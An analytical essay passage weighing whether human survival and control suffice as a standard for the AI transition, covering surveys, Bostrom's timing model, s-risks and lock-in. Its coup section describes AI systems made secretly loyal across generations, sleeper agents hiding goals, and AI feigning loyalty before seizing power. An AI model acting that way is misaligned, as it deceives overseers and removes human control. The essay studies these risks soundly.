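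Human control came up more explicitly in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

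This is the closest any pair of governments has come to the third bar, but the agreement is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. It covers only military decisions, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A democracy and a one-party state can also both endorse "human control" without agreeing on which humans should have it.

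Later the same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a ban on superintelligence. Wang made a milder request, asking AI researchers to depart from their default path. Both used the same warning, though they drew different policies from it.

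Whenever a text comes closer to binding its signatories, either fewer people sign it or its demands are weaker. The company heads signed a sentence about extinction that committed them to nothing, and later a text on audits that didn't mention extinction, but they didn't sign the prohibition. This doesn't refute the political case, because agreements on arms control and pollution also began with vague declarations. But the long lists of names are evidence of agreement about what would be terrible, and much weaker evidence of agreement about what to give up to prevent it.

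Many people also want more from the AI transition than the minimal standard requires. In July 2026, over 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed *We Must Act Now*, a warning about the economic consequences of advanced AI. According to CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they want governments and businesses to prepare for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. The signatories would presumably hesitate to call the transition a success if it threw most people out of work.

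### What the public thinks

Signatories are self-selected, so surveys are a better guide to how widely people share the standard. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. The researchers also adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. It is more revealing to ask which step down is bigger. Far fewer people die in the step from 80 to 100 percent than in the first step, so someone who considers it the bigger one thinks extinction is uniquely bad.

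The psychologists gave different groups different versions of the question. These are the results for the British public:

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| The question reminds people to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
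| The question says that humanity, if it survives, will have a very long and wonderful future | 77% |

The minimal standard draws its line between the second outcome, in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and the third, in which it kills everyone. The second can count as a success if the survivors recover and stay in charge. In the basic version, about three-quarters of people saw the bigger drop between no catastrophe and billions of deaths. They seem to have been thinking mainly of the victims, because more people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed nobody. The public therefore agrees that extinction would be a failure but would probably not count every better outcome as a success.

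The last row raises another difficulty for the minimal standard. People's judgement of extinction depended heavily on what kind of future the survivors would have, which the standard deliberately leaves out.

Opinion on superintelligence itself looks cautious. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its 2025 statement. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5 percent favoured the fast, lightly regulated development under way at the time. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its questions call for some care. The 64 percent also combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. Both groups can support the same ban this year, but they would disagree once somebody produced good evidence of safety.

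### Whom the agreement leaves out

Some people reject the standard outright. A few philosophers think it would be better if humans stopped having children, and people who give priority to preventing suffering may doubt that a long human future would be worth the suffering it would involve. Others would welcome AI as humanity's successor. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, has argued that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it.

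Rawls answers part of this by including only "reasonable" outlooks in his consensus, meaning those whose holders are willing to live with others on fair terms. A person may privately think the end of humanity would be no great loss and still accept that nobody may kill eight billion people who disagree. She can therefore join an agreement against AI projects that might kill them.

The answer doesn't work if humanity ends peacefully, as it does in Tegmark's Descendants scenario, where robotic children gradually replace people. Those who joined for the sake of the human species would consider this a disaster, but anyone who joined only to prevent killing would see nothing to prevent.

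### How much risk, and how long a wait

People who classify every outcome the same way can still disagree about which gambles to take. The minimal standard doesn't determine whether a 5 percent chance of failure is acceptable, or whether cutting it to 4 percent would be worth another decade without superintelligence. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how widely the answers can differ. It takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only the interests of people now alive.

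The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence ended ageing, so that everybody faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

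(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends mostly on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Most of the paper is about how long to wait, since now and never are not the only options. Safety research lowers the risk over time, but 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In a basic version of the paper's model, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom adds that researchers may learn fastest once they can study the finished system. This favours building it quickly and then pausing before its full release, often for a few months or years.

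He also adds risk aversion to the model. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, which suggests that the thousandth extra year is worth less to them than the tenth. Allowing for this lengthens the best delay somewhat. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens it in the version of the model based only on length of life.

A small calculation shows why people who agree about extinction might still want different launch dates. Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well. Somebody whose chance of dying in the coming year is m gains from waiting that year only if the chance of a good launch rises above 0.8 / (1 − m). (This counts only the chance of living to see a good launch, which matters far more than one ordinary year if the life afterwards lasts for centuries.)

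| Who is waiting | Risk of dying during the year | Chance of a good launch needed next year |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 80.06% |
| Someone with the average risk in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 82.1% |
| A frail person in their late eighties | 15% | 94.1% |
| Someone with a serious cancer | 30% | Impossible (over 100%) |

Humanity is in much the same position as the 20-year-old. If its yearly risk of extinction from other causes were 0.1 percent, waiting a year would be worthwhile if the chance of a good launch rose to 80.08 percent. The patient with cancer should want to launch today however much safer next year's system would be. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He thinks people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date, and that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore lean towards launching sooner.

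One reply is that old people have already had a full life and so have less at stake. Bostrom answers with a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Another reply is that old people care about their grandchildren. Bostrom agrees, but adds that young people have grandparents to care about too.

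The paper has drawn strong criticism. One commenter on the version Bostrom posted on a forum called it a calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote the surgery metaphor as though it justified going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue for this stance as the correct one, but thinks it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views each get some say. The paper says it recommends no policy, partly because nobody controls the date and partly because a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects.

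Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. If he has about 25 years left, the paper's simplest model implies that he should accept a 98 percent chance of dying in the launch. Bostrom could fairly answer that this model isn't his final position. Still, probably few people would take that bet, and the model leaves out the usual reasons for refusing it, such as wanting their children to outlive them or wanting the world to go on.

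The comparison with surgery also leaves out two differences. If a hundred patients have an operation with a 97 percent death rate, about three survive, and the patients' families and country carry on. When superintelligence fails, everyone dies together. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, so a model based on it can't capture the difference. And a patient consents to an operation that risks only her own life, whereas a launch would risk the lives of eight billion people.

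The paper's argument still matters in practice, because voters and governments usually care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in a thousand years. A politician with a dying parent may find the case for speed natural. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. It also points out that spreading better safety methods may not always lower existential risk, if those methods make such people willing to launch sooner.

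People who disagree about the odds might still agree on who should decide. The 2025 statement moves toward this by making the end of the prohibition depend on scientific consensus and public support. Such a procedure could attract people who would never agree on an acceptable percentage, but some people would lose whatever the public decided. If it voted to wait twenty years, most people now over 80 would die before the launch. If it voted to go ahead, those who had voted against would face the same chance of dying as everyone else.

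## The objection from tyrannical, empty and suffering-filled survivals

The minimal success standard is easy to agree on because it leaves open what life should be like after the AI transition, and critics object to it for the same reason. They argue that an outcome could meet the standard even if one person ruled everyone else forever, if machines that feel nothing held most of the galaxy, or if the future contained far more suffering than Earth has ever had.

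### Why past tyrannies were short

Totalitarian governments try to control almost everything their subjects do, and the best-known ones did not last. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. The economist Bryan Caplan, in extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. If it was luck, a future dictator could learn from those regimes' mistakes.

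Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession, because a regime outlives its founder only if the next leader believes in it too. If each leader rules for 20 years, and each new one has a 90 percent chance of staying true to the founder's ideas, the regime has about a 35 percent chance of lasting 200 years and about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 1,000.

Free countries make succession harder for a totalitarian state. To keep up with richer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it wouldn't have to take this risk. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that helps dictators solve the problem of succession, and about political movement towards world government.

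On Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan quotes his estimate from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats permanent totalitarianism as less likely than some other global catastrophes, though with a great deal of uncertainty.

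People might bring about such a government while trying to prevent extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a world in which small terrorist groups can make a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. Humanity could then expect 95 percent of that value, compared with 99 percent without the government. Creating the government is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5 percent, but someone who cared only about survival would create it to remove a risk of any size.

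One reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a world government with a carefully written constitution would be safer than an empire that arose by conquest, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to blame. Another answered that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

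A dictator needs other people's help, and they can desert him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what might happen once AI can do the work of his soldiers, officials and workers, and surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy.

A head of state could get machines loyal to him personally. For example, during a crisis with a rival country, the army might buy robots to replace its soldiers. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president. In the rush, nobody specifies which takes priority. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

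The head of an AI company might also tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually, the army could buy robots that pass every security test and later seize the capital. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

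Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to design secret weapons or to hack the army's existing robots. They might not need a large force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from stepping in.

None of these cases requires the AI to go rogue, since it may do exactly what somebody wants. If it only pretends to be loyal, the plotters may win and then lose power to it. Davidson and colleagues add that a coup in the leading AI country could give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world.

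They think that countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start early enough. Independent experts would check AI systems for secret loyalties, several organisations would have access to the best systems, and armies would buy from more than one supplier so that no single person could command enough machines for a coup. But anyone who aims only at the survival of the species has little reason to take these precautions.

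### How AGI could make a regime permanent

Seizing power doesn't solve the problem of succession. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI could solve it. They assume that a regime already dominates the world, at least for a while, and wants to stay in power. It could then proceed as follows:

1. It records its goals in detail. Written laws are a poor record, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think about a new technology. The regime could instead store an AI that had spent years learning its founder's views, or perhaps a digital copy of his mind, and consult it whenever a hard case came up.
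2. It keeps many copies of the record in different places. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of going bad in a given year, independently of the others, and the regime compares nine copies every year and restores them all to the majority version. An error survives only if at least five copies go bad in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 80 million. Over a million years that adds up to only about 1.2 percent. With eleven copies it would be about 0.04 percent.
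3. It builds AI systems that share its goals. This is easier than the alignment problem most researchers worry about. The systems only need to be about as capable as humans, and they can be slow and expensive, because the regime can forbid anyone to build better ones.
4. It stops those systems from changing their minds. They have to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might alter their goals. The regime can reset them regularly to an earlier version, test them in simulated crises, and have copies that have learned less check the decisions of those that have learned more. For an important decision, it can wake several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree.
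5. It uses its AI systems for everything it needs to survive, so strikes and mutinies no longer threaten it. It also watches everybody else closely enough to stop them building serious weapons or leaving to found a rival state.

Constant AI surveillance of everyone would have been unaffordable at 2022 prices, but it could become affordable. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent, so a full-time AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade in the past. Ten years of such progress would reduce the annual cost to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion, and AGI could also make the world much richer. The regime could probably also get by with far less surveillance.

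If some argument kept turning loyal AI systems against the regime, the regime could keep that argument from reaching them. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy and halt technological progress, so that it never had to apply its goals to a new situation. Natural disasters wouldn't help its opponents much. An asteroid or volcano does most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust and killing plants, which wouldn't stop machines that run on nuclear power.

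Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation. They also think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. They admit they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

The third step creates a problem for the minimal standard. Learning to make AI reliably do what its owner wants would greatly reduce the danger of an AI takeover, but it would also increase the danger of dictatorship, because it would give a dictator the enforcers he needs.

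### A rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's civilisation of unconscious machines may have factories, laboratories and even concerts, but no one to experience them. Humans have died out in this version, so it fails even the minimal standard of human survival.

Other versions are harder to exclude. Suppose everybody moves into a computer over the next few centuries, and each digital copy talks, works and jokes just like the original. If the copies aren't conscious, everyone has died. But the copies would still vote and say that humanity was alive and in charge. No widely accepted test could show whether they were conscious, since a good copy would give the same answers either way.

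Or suppose people stay on Earth and remain free, but send out machines that fill the galaxy with industry that benefits nobody. Humanity survives and keeps control, but it uses very little of what it could have. Bostrom also gives milder cases, in which there is much less consciousness than there could have been, or a vast number of minds are much less happy than they might be, or minds are happy but their lives lack something else of great importance.

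How bad emptiness is depends on one's ethics. If people on Earth live well and leave the stars to machines, nobody has a complaint, and someone who cares only about the people who exist may see nothing wrong. The digital copies are more serious on any view that objects to people dying by mistake. The mistake would also be nearly impossible to discover, because a civilisation of unconscious machines, unlike a tyranny, has no victims who might protest.

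### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by what would cause them.

Suffering can be a by-product, as it is on factory farms, which keep animals in misery because it is the cheapest way to produce meat. A company might similarly find that digital minds learn faster if some of their training signals are painful. An advanced AI might simulate millions of people to predict their behavior, and people might buy violent games in which the characters can feel. Baumann calls these s-risks incidental.

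He calls them agential if somebody wants the suffering. A sadist might own a computer that runs a billion minds. A government might punish its enemies endlessly. It might also threaten mass torture to make an opponent give in, and then carry out the threat.

Suffering could also occur without anyone causing it, for example if there were wild animals on many planets. Baumann finds such natural s-risks less worrying, since there is no sign of animal life elsewhere. If humans took wildlife to other planets and it suffered there, he would class that as an incidental s-risk.

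Factory farming is the critics' best evidence, although it is a precedent for an s-risk and not one itself, because the term applies only to suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. Humans already run the world, many of them live in free and prosperous democracies, and they keep animals in terrible conditions because it is cheap. A free and prosperous humanity could treat digital minds the same way and still pass the first three bars.

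Some writers think preventing outcomes like this should come before almost everything else. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when it is acceptable to put others at risk. If you are driving an injured stranger to hospital to save her from a life of chronic pain, it seems right to drive a little faster than usual, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. But it would be wrong to endanger them to give your passenger a more intense pleasure. Knutsson calls a benefit that doesn't relieve anything bad a "pure benefit", and he thinks it is especially hard to justify risking one person's agony for somebody else's pure benefit.

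A happy life for a person who would otherwise never exist may be a pure benefit, because nobody suffers from not being born. If so, protecting a long human future means risking agony for some future beings, who can't consent, to give others a benefit they would never have missed. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't increase it.

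This argument is much weaker for people who are already alive. They would lose the rest of their lives in extinction, and most want to go on living, so saving them is more like driving to the hospital.

In practice, the measures Knutsson favours are fairly uncontroversial. He reports that Althaus, Baumann, Gloor and others have identified conflict, large-scale space settlement and malevolent leaders among the things that make s-risks more likely or more severe. He adds the ability to create huge numbers of new beings. Someone who wants humanity to survive can also want to prevent wars and keep malevolent people out of power.

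### When survival looks worse than extinction

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi set out a more radical argument that human survival itself is bad on average. They don't endorse this argument, but use it to show that one defence of maxipok has problematic implications.

It starts from a common intuition about happiness. If a hundred billion people were living wonderful lives, free and at peace, on an unspoiled Earth or wherever else they chose, a society ten times the size wouldn't seem anything like ten times better. Perhaps the smaller society would already be close to the highest value any future could have.

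Suffering seems different, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems much worse, perhaps ten times worse, and there is no obvious point at which more victims stop making things worse. So there may be a low limit to how good an outcome can be, but no limit to how bad.

Let the utopia be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let the worst realistic hell be worth −B. If q is the chance that survival leads to the hell, and survival otherwise leads to the utopia, then survival is worse than extinction on average if

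(1 − q) × 1 − q × B < 0

which happens if q is greater than 1 / (1 + B).

Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a hell that used all of them would be at least 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good, survival is bad on average even if the chance of such a hell is only about 1 in 10²², which is roughly the chance of getting 73 heads in a row with a fair coin. MacAskill and Assadi say that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do.

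One can avoid this conclusion by denying that there is a low ceiling on how good a future can be. If ten happy planets are ten times as good as one, the best futures are also enormously good, and the possibility of hellish ones no longer settles the question. MacAskill and Assadi also have doubts about the ceiling, because it implies that what people should do today could depend on how well life went in ancient societies or among distant aliens, which seems absurd.

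One can also insist that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. MacAskill and Assadi test that idea with a gamble. A hell is certain to come unless somebody uses a machine that might painlessly end everything first. If the machine fails, it will produce a hell with ten times as many victims. If that is ten times as bad, the machine is worth using only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of working. (The paper gives the threshold as below 10 percent, which seems to be a slip, since it is the chance of the larger hell that must be below 10 percent.) But if badness had a limit and the first hell were already close to it, the larger hell would be hardly any worse, so the machine would be worth using at almost any odds, a conclusion few people would be comfortable with.

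The probability is harder to dispute, because nobody knows enough about the far future to say that the chance of a vast hell is below 1 in 10²². One can still refuse to let such tiny chances decide everything. Philosophers sometimes put an upper limit on value so that tiny chances of enormous rewards don't dominate their decisions. Unless they also set a lower limit, tiny chances of enormous suffering can still dominate those decisions.

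But ignoring tiny chances doesn't fully answer the argument. If the worst realistic hell is only 100 times as bad as the utopia is good, survival is bad on average once the chance of the hell exceeds about 1 percent. Someone who takes Baumann's examples seriously might well think the chance is higher.

The argument also assumes that human extinction would prevent a future full of suffering. But an AI that killed everybody would still exist, and it might run simulations that contain suffering. If humans survived a good transition, they might be able to relieve any suffering they found on other planets. So even someone who accepts every other premise would have no reason to welcome extinction by AI.

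The minimal standard gives a strange result in the case of the machine. A hell with humans in charge meets the standard, but the outcome in which the machine works, where nobody suffers but humanity is extinct, does not. Bostrom avoids part of the problem by stating that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

### Six futures and four bars

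The table compares six futures with the bars described at the beginning, leaving out the distinction between some people surviving and the species surviving.

| Future | Humanity survives | Survives and keeps control | No existential catastrophe | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person rules the world forever through loyal AI | Passes | Disputed | Fails | Fails |
| A world dictatorship falls after 80 years and freedom returns | Passes | Passes in the end | Passes, if nothing worse follows | Only if risk is then low |
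| Unconscious machines replace all humans | Fails | Fails | Fails, if value needs consciousness | Fails, on the same condition |
| Free people stay on Earth while unconscious machines use up the galaxy | Passes | Passes | Fails, if the rest of the galaxy matters | Fails, on the same condition |
| Free people live well by exploiting trillions of suffering digital minds forever | Passes | Passes | Fails, if those minds count | Fails, on the same condition |
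| Free people face a 20 percent risk of extinction every century | Passes so far | Passes so far | Passes so far | Fails |

The permanent dictator's result in the second column is disputed because he is human, so he passes if any human being in charge is enough but fails if most people must have a say. The last two columns contain many conditions because nobody can fill them in without deciding what is valuable.

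### The dilemma about "potential"

Defenders of a low bar can read the word "potential" in Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe broadly or narrowly, and both readings cause trouble.

Read broadly, the standard excludes permanent tyranny, an empty galaxy and suffering on a vast scale, because each would destroy humanity's potential. But people then have to agree on whether digital minds can suffer, how much freedom a good society needs, and whether it matters if distant stars go unused, so the standard is no longer minimal. A bishop and a libertarian could easily agree to prevent extinction but might argue about these questions for a long time.

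On a narrow reading, humanity keeps its potential as long as it survives and some humans are in charge. Almost anybody can apply this test, and most people can support it. But a free society with trillions of suffering minds passes it, and a dictatorship perhaps does too.

People may be tempted to switch between the broad and narrow readings of "existential risk". Somebody might defend its importance by pointing out that it includes permanent tyranny and futures full of suffering, then spend all their time and money on preventing extinction and AI takeover. The broad reading widens the cause's appeal, but it doesn't ensure that anybody is working on s-risks or coups.

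The dilemma is less severe if the standard can exclude the worst futures without relying on a complete theory of the good. People can agree that torture is terrible without agreeing on what makes a life go well.

### Whether survivors could put things right

Defenders of a low bar can reply that survivors may repair a bad world, whereas extinction is permanent. If the choice is between extinction and a tyranny that might fall, this is a strong reason to prefer the tyranny.

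The argument that survivors can repair a bad world later works less well for the futures that critics have in mind. Repair requires somebody who notices that something is wrong and has the power to change it. People living under an AI-enforced dictatorship know what is wrong but can't change it. In a world of unconscious machines, none of the machines would feel that anything was missing, even though they had the power to change it. Suffering digital minds know what is happening to them, but the people who could free them profit from their work. This last case offers the most hope because those people could change their minds, as slave-owning societies eventually did, though they might first hand the decision to institutions designed never to change.

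According to *Stable totalitarianism*, every past totalitarian regime eventually gave way to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. This history seems to support the defenders, although North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. But AGI could remove all three causes. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, its machines would not mutiny, and a stored copy of the founder's views would not change over time.

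It isn't enough for conditions to be good on average, either. If tyrannies arise from time to time, and each has even a small chance of making itself permanent, one will probably succeed eventually. A free society could prevent this only by permanently securing itself against tyranny, which would also be a kind of lock-in.

There are reasons not to be too pessimistic. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Ending old age might therefore help tyrants less than Caplan feared, though machines could still protect them against coups. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weak points of his case and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".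 The later work by Finnveden and colleagues explains much of how lock-in could happen, but it can't show that anybody will build such a regime.

A new tyranny would also need time to become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who at first can hold power for only ten years. He uses that time to secure another twenty years, and by the end of them he has AGI and can stay in power permanently. So his opponents' chances are best at the start and get worse as he replaces the people he depends on. The fact that tyrannies have usually ended is a good reason to resist a new one quickly, but it doesn't justify assuming that the new one will end by itself.

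Even a tyranny that eventually ends can last a very long time. A regime with a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year will last 1,000 years on average. That is a tiny fraction of a billion-year future, but about forty generations would live their whole lives under it.

### Adding a ban on the worst outcomes

A defender can also accept the objection and change the standard, so that the transition succeeds if humanity survives, keeps control of its future, and avoids both permanent tyranny and suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, argues that almost all plausible value systems give people a reason to avoid such suffering, because nearly everyone agrees that involuntary suffering is bad, all else being equal. The bishop and the libertarian could probably accept this version too.

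I think this is the best of the replies, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the standard attractive. People would have to decide which beings can suffer, probably before anyone knew how to tell, and how much suffering is too much. Knutsson counts a future with vast severe suffering as an s-risk even if it also contains many fortunate lives. Someone who thinks enough happiness can make up for suffering might call the same future a success.

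The ban does little to prevent an empty galaxy, which would contain no suffering and could come about without a tyrant. A cautious addition would forbid replacing people with machines until there is good evidence that the machines are conscious. This would prevent humanity from dying out in the mistaken belief that its successors were conscious, but it wouldn't make anyone fill the galaxy with happy minds.

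Different parts of the new standard could also conflict. If a policy cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of a permanent hell by half a point, the standard wouldn't settle whether to adopt it. People who agree on the list of failures would still have to judge how much worse one is than another, which is the kind of question a minimal standard was supposed to avoid.

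A ban on hells would also require permanent lock-in, because it would achieve little if a later government could repeal it, and somebody would have to enforce it on every powerful computer. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve basic human rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes. A machine that enforced one short prohibition and left everything else to voters would be far less dangerous than one that enforced a whole ideology. But it would still have to inspect private computers and overpower anyone who resisted, and whoever controlled its updates could use it to impose the tyranny that the ban was meant to prevent.

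## Whether surviving futures tend to become good ones

Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, which makes sense if they are all about equally good, or if nobody alive today can make them better. If neither is true, the rule leaves out much of what people could do for the future.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead accepted that what matters most is how well the far future goes, but he thought Bostrom had compared too few ways of improving it. Bostrom had shown that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speeding up progress, but people can also change the course civilisation takes. The men who wrote the American constitution, for example, could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to amend. If some of today's institutions or values last as long as civilisation does, slightly better ones would make every later century slightly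 better. Beckstead called such effects trajectory changes.

He agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better by improving social norms. But the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, since someone might have a fair chance of improving a norm and almost no chance of preventing extinction.

Bostrom answered that one can always make a principle more likely to be right by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best", which gives no useful guidance. He added that many bad trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is one. In a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If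 plausible futures vary continuously, people need a more complicated calculation. He mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, but allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the future by degrees.

### Dichotomy and the world government

MacAskill and Assadi made Bostrom's condition precise in a claim they call Dichotomy. They measure a future by the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one near zero and one at a high positive value, and no action can move the future outside them.

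They also split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. Px and Kx are the figures if somebody takes action x. Pb and Kb are the figures for a baseline b, in which the person wastes the time or money instead. The gain from the action is then

Px × Kx − Pb × Kb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

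The action's existential impact, (Px − Pb)Kb, comes from making catastrophe less likely. Its trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), comes from making the surviving futures better. Someone following maxipok considers only existential impact.

In the earlier example, a world government cuts the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but makes the future permanently 5 percent worse. If Kb is 1, its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so creating the government does more harm than good. Someone following maxipok would still create it, because a loss of 5 percent is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

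Someone who believes Dichotomy could reject the case as described. On their view, a somewhat authoritarian government would either ruin nearly everything, in which case maxipok would oppose it, or eventually lead to a future about as good as any other. They think the future won't stay 5 percent worse for a billion years.

MacAskill and Assadi take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously, although it looks false at first sight. A dictator with permanent power might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between.

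### Convergence on the good

One argument develops Bostrom's remark about good civilisations approaching the best course. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 percent, just as an object that drifts close enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes, while one further away escapes.

One economic reason to expect surviving futures to become good is that what people want for themselves tends to level off as they get richer, but what they want for the world may not. Suppose a woman spends the first $100,000 of her yearly income on herself and the rest on doing good. If she earns $200,000, she gives away half, and if she earns a trillion dollars, she gives away all but a ten-millionth. If people become rich enough to own star systems, even a weak wish to do good could decide how they use nearly all of them.

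MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish desires don't always level off as people gain resources. Someone may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for their own sake. One person who wants to be the richest in the world is satisfied once she is, but if a thousand people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend everything on a moral cause may also choose the wrong one, for example by filling the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

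One reader of the argument suggested that moral causes might converge too. People who want to do whatever is right can share their evidence and should gradually come to agree. But this applies only to people who would give up their cause after losing an argument. Someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows might agree on every fact and still want different things.

Powerful people may also ignore moral arguments or avoid them. A dictator might learn what is right and not care. If he suspects that a moral argument would change his mind, he can avoid hearing it, or irreversibly commit his resources to his present goals. So even if some moral truths would move anyone who understood them, a civilisation could survive for a billion years without acting on them.

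Convergence looks most likely where many people can argue freely and change course afterwards. It is therefore a weak defence of Dichotomy, because long before anything counts as a catastrophe, people can influence how free the debate is and how widely power is shared.

### A low ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also be true because a nearly perfect future is easy to reach. Suppose value always rises with the total of everybody's well-being but never passes a fixed limit. If the limit is low, almost any large and happy civilisation comes close to it.

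The idea has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that the free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people described earlier is guaranteed. Their common-sense intuition is that no future is good enough to justify giving up this guarantee for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

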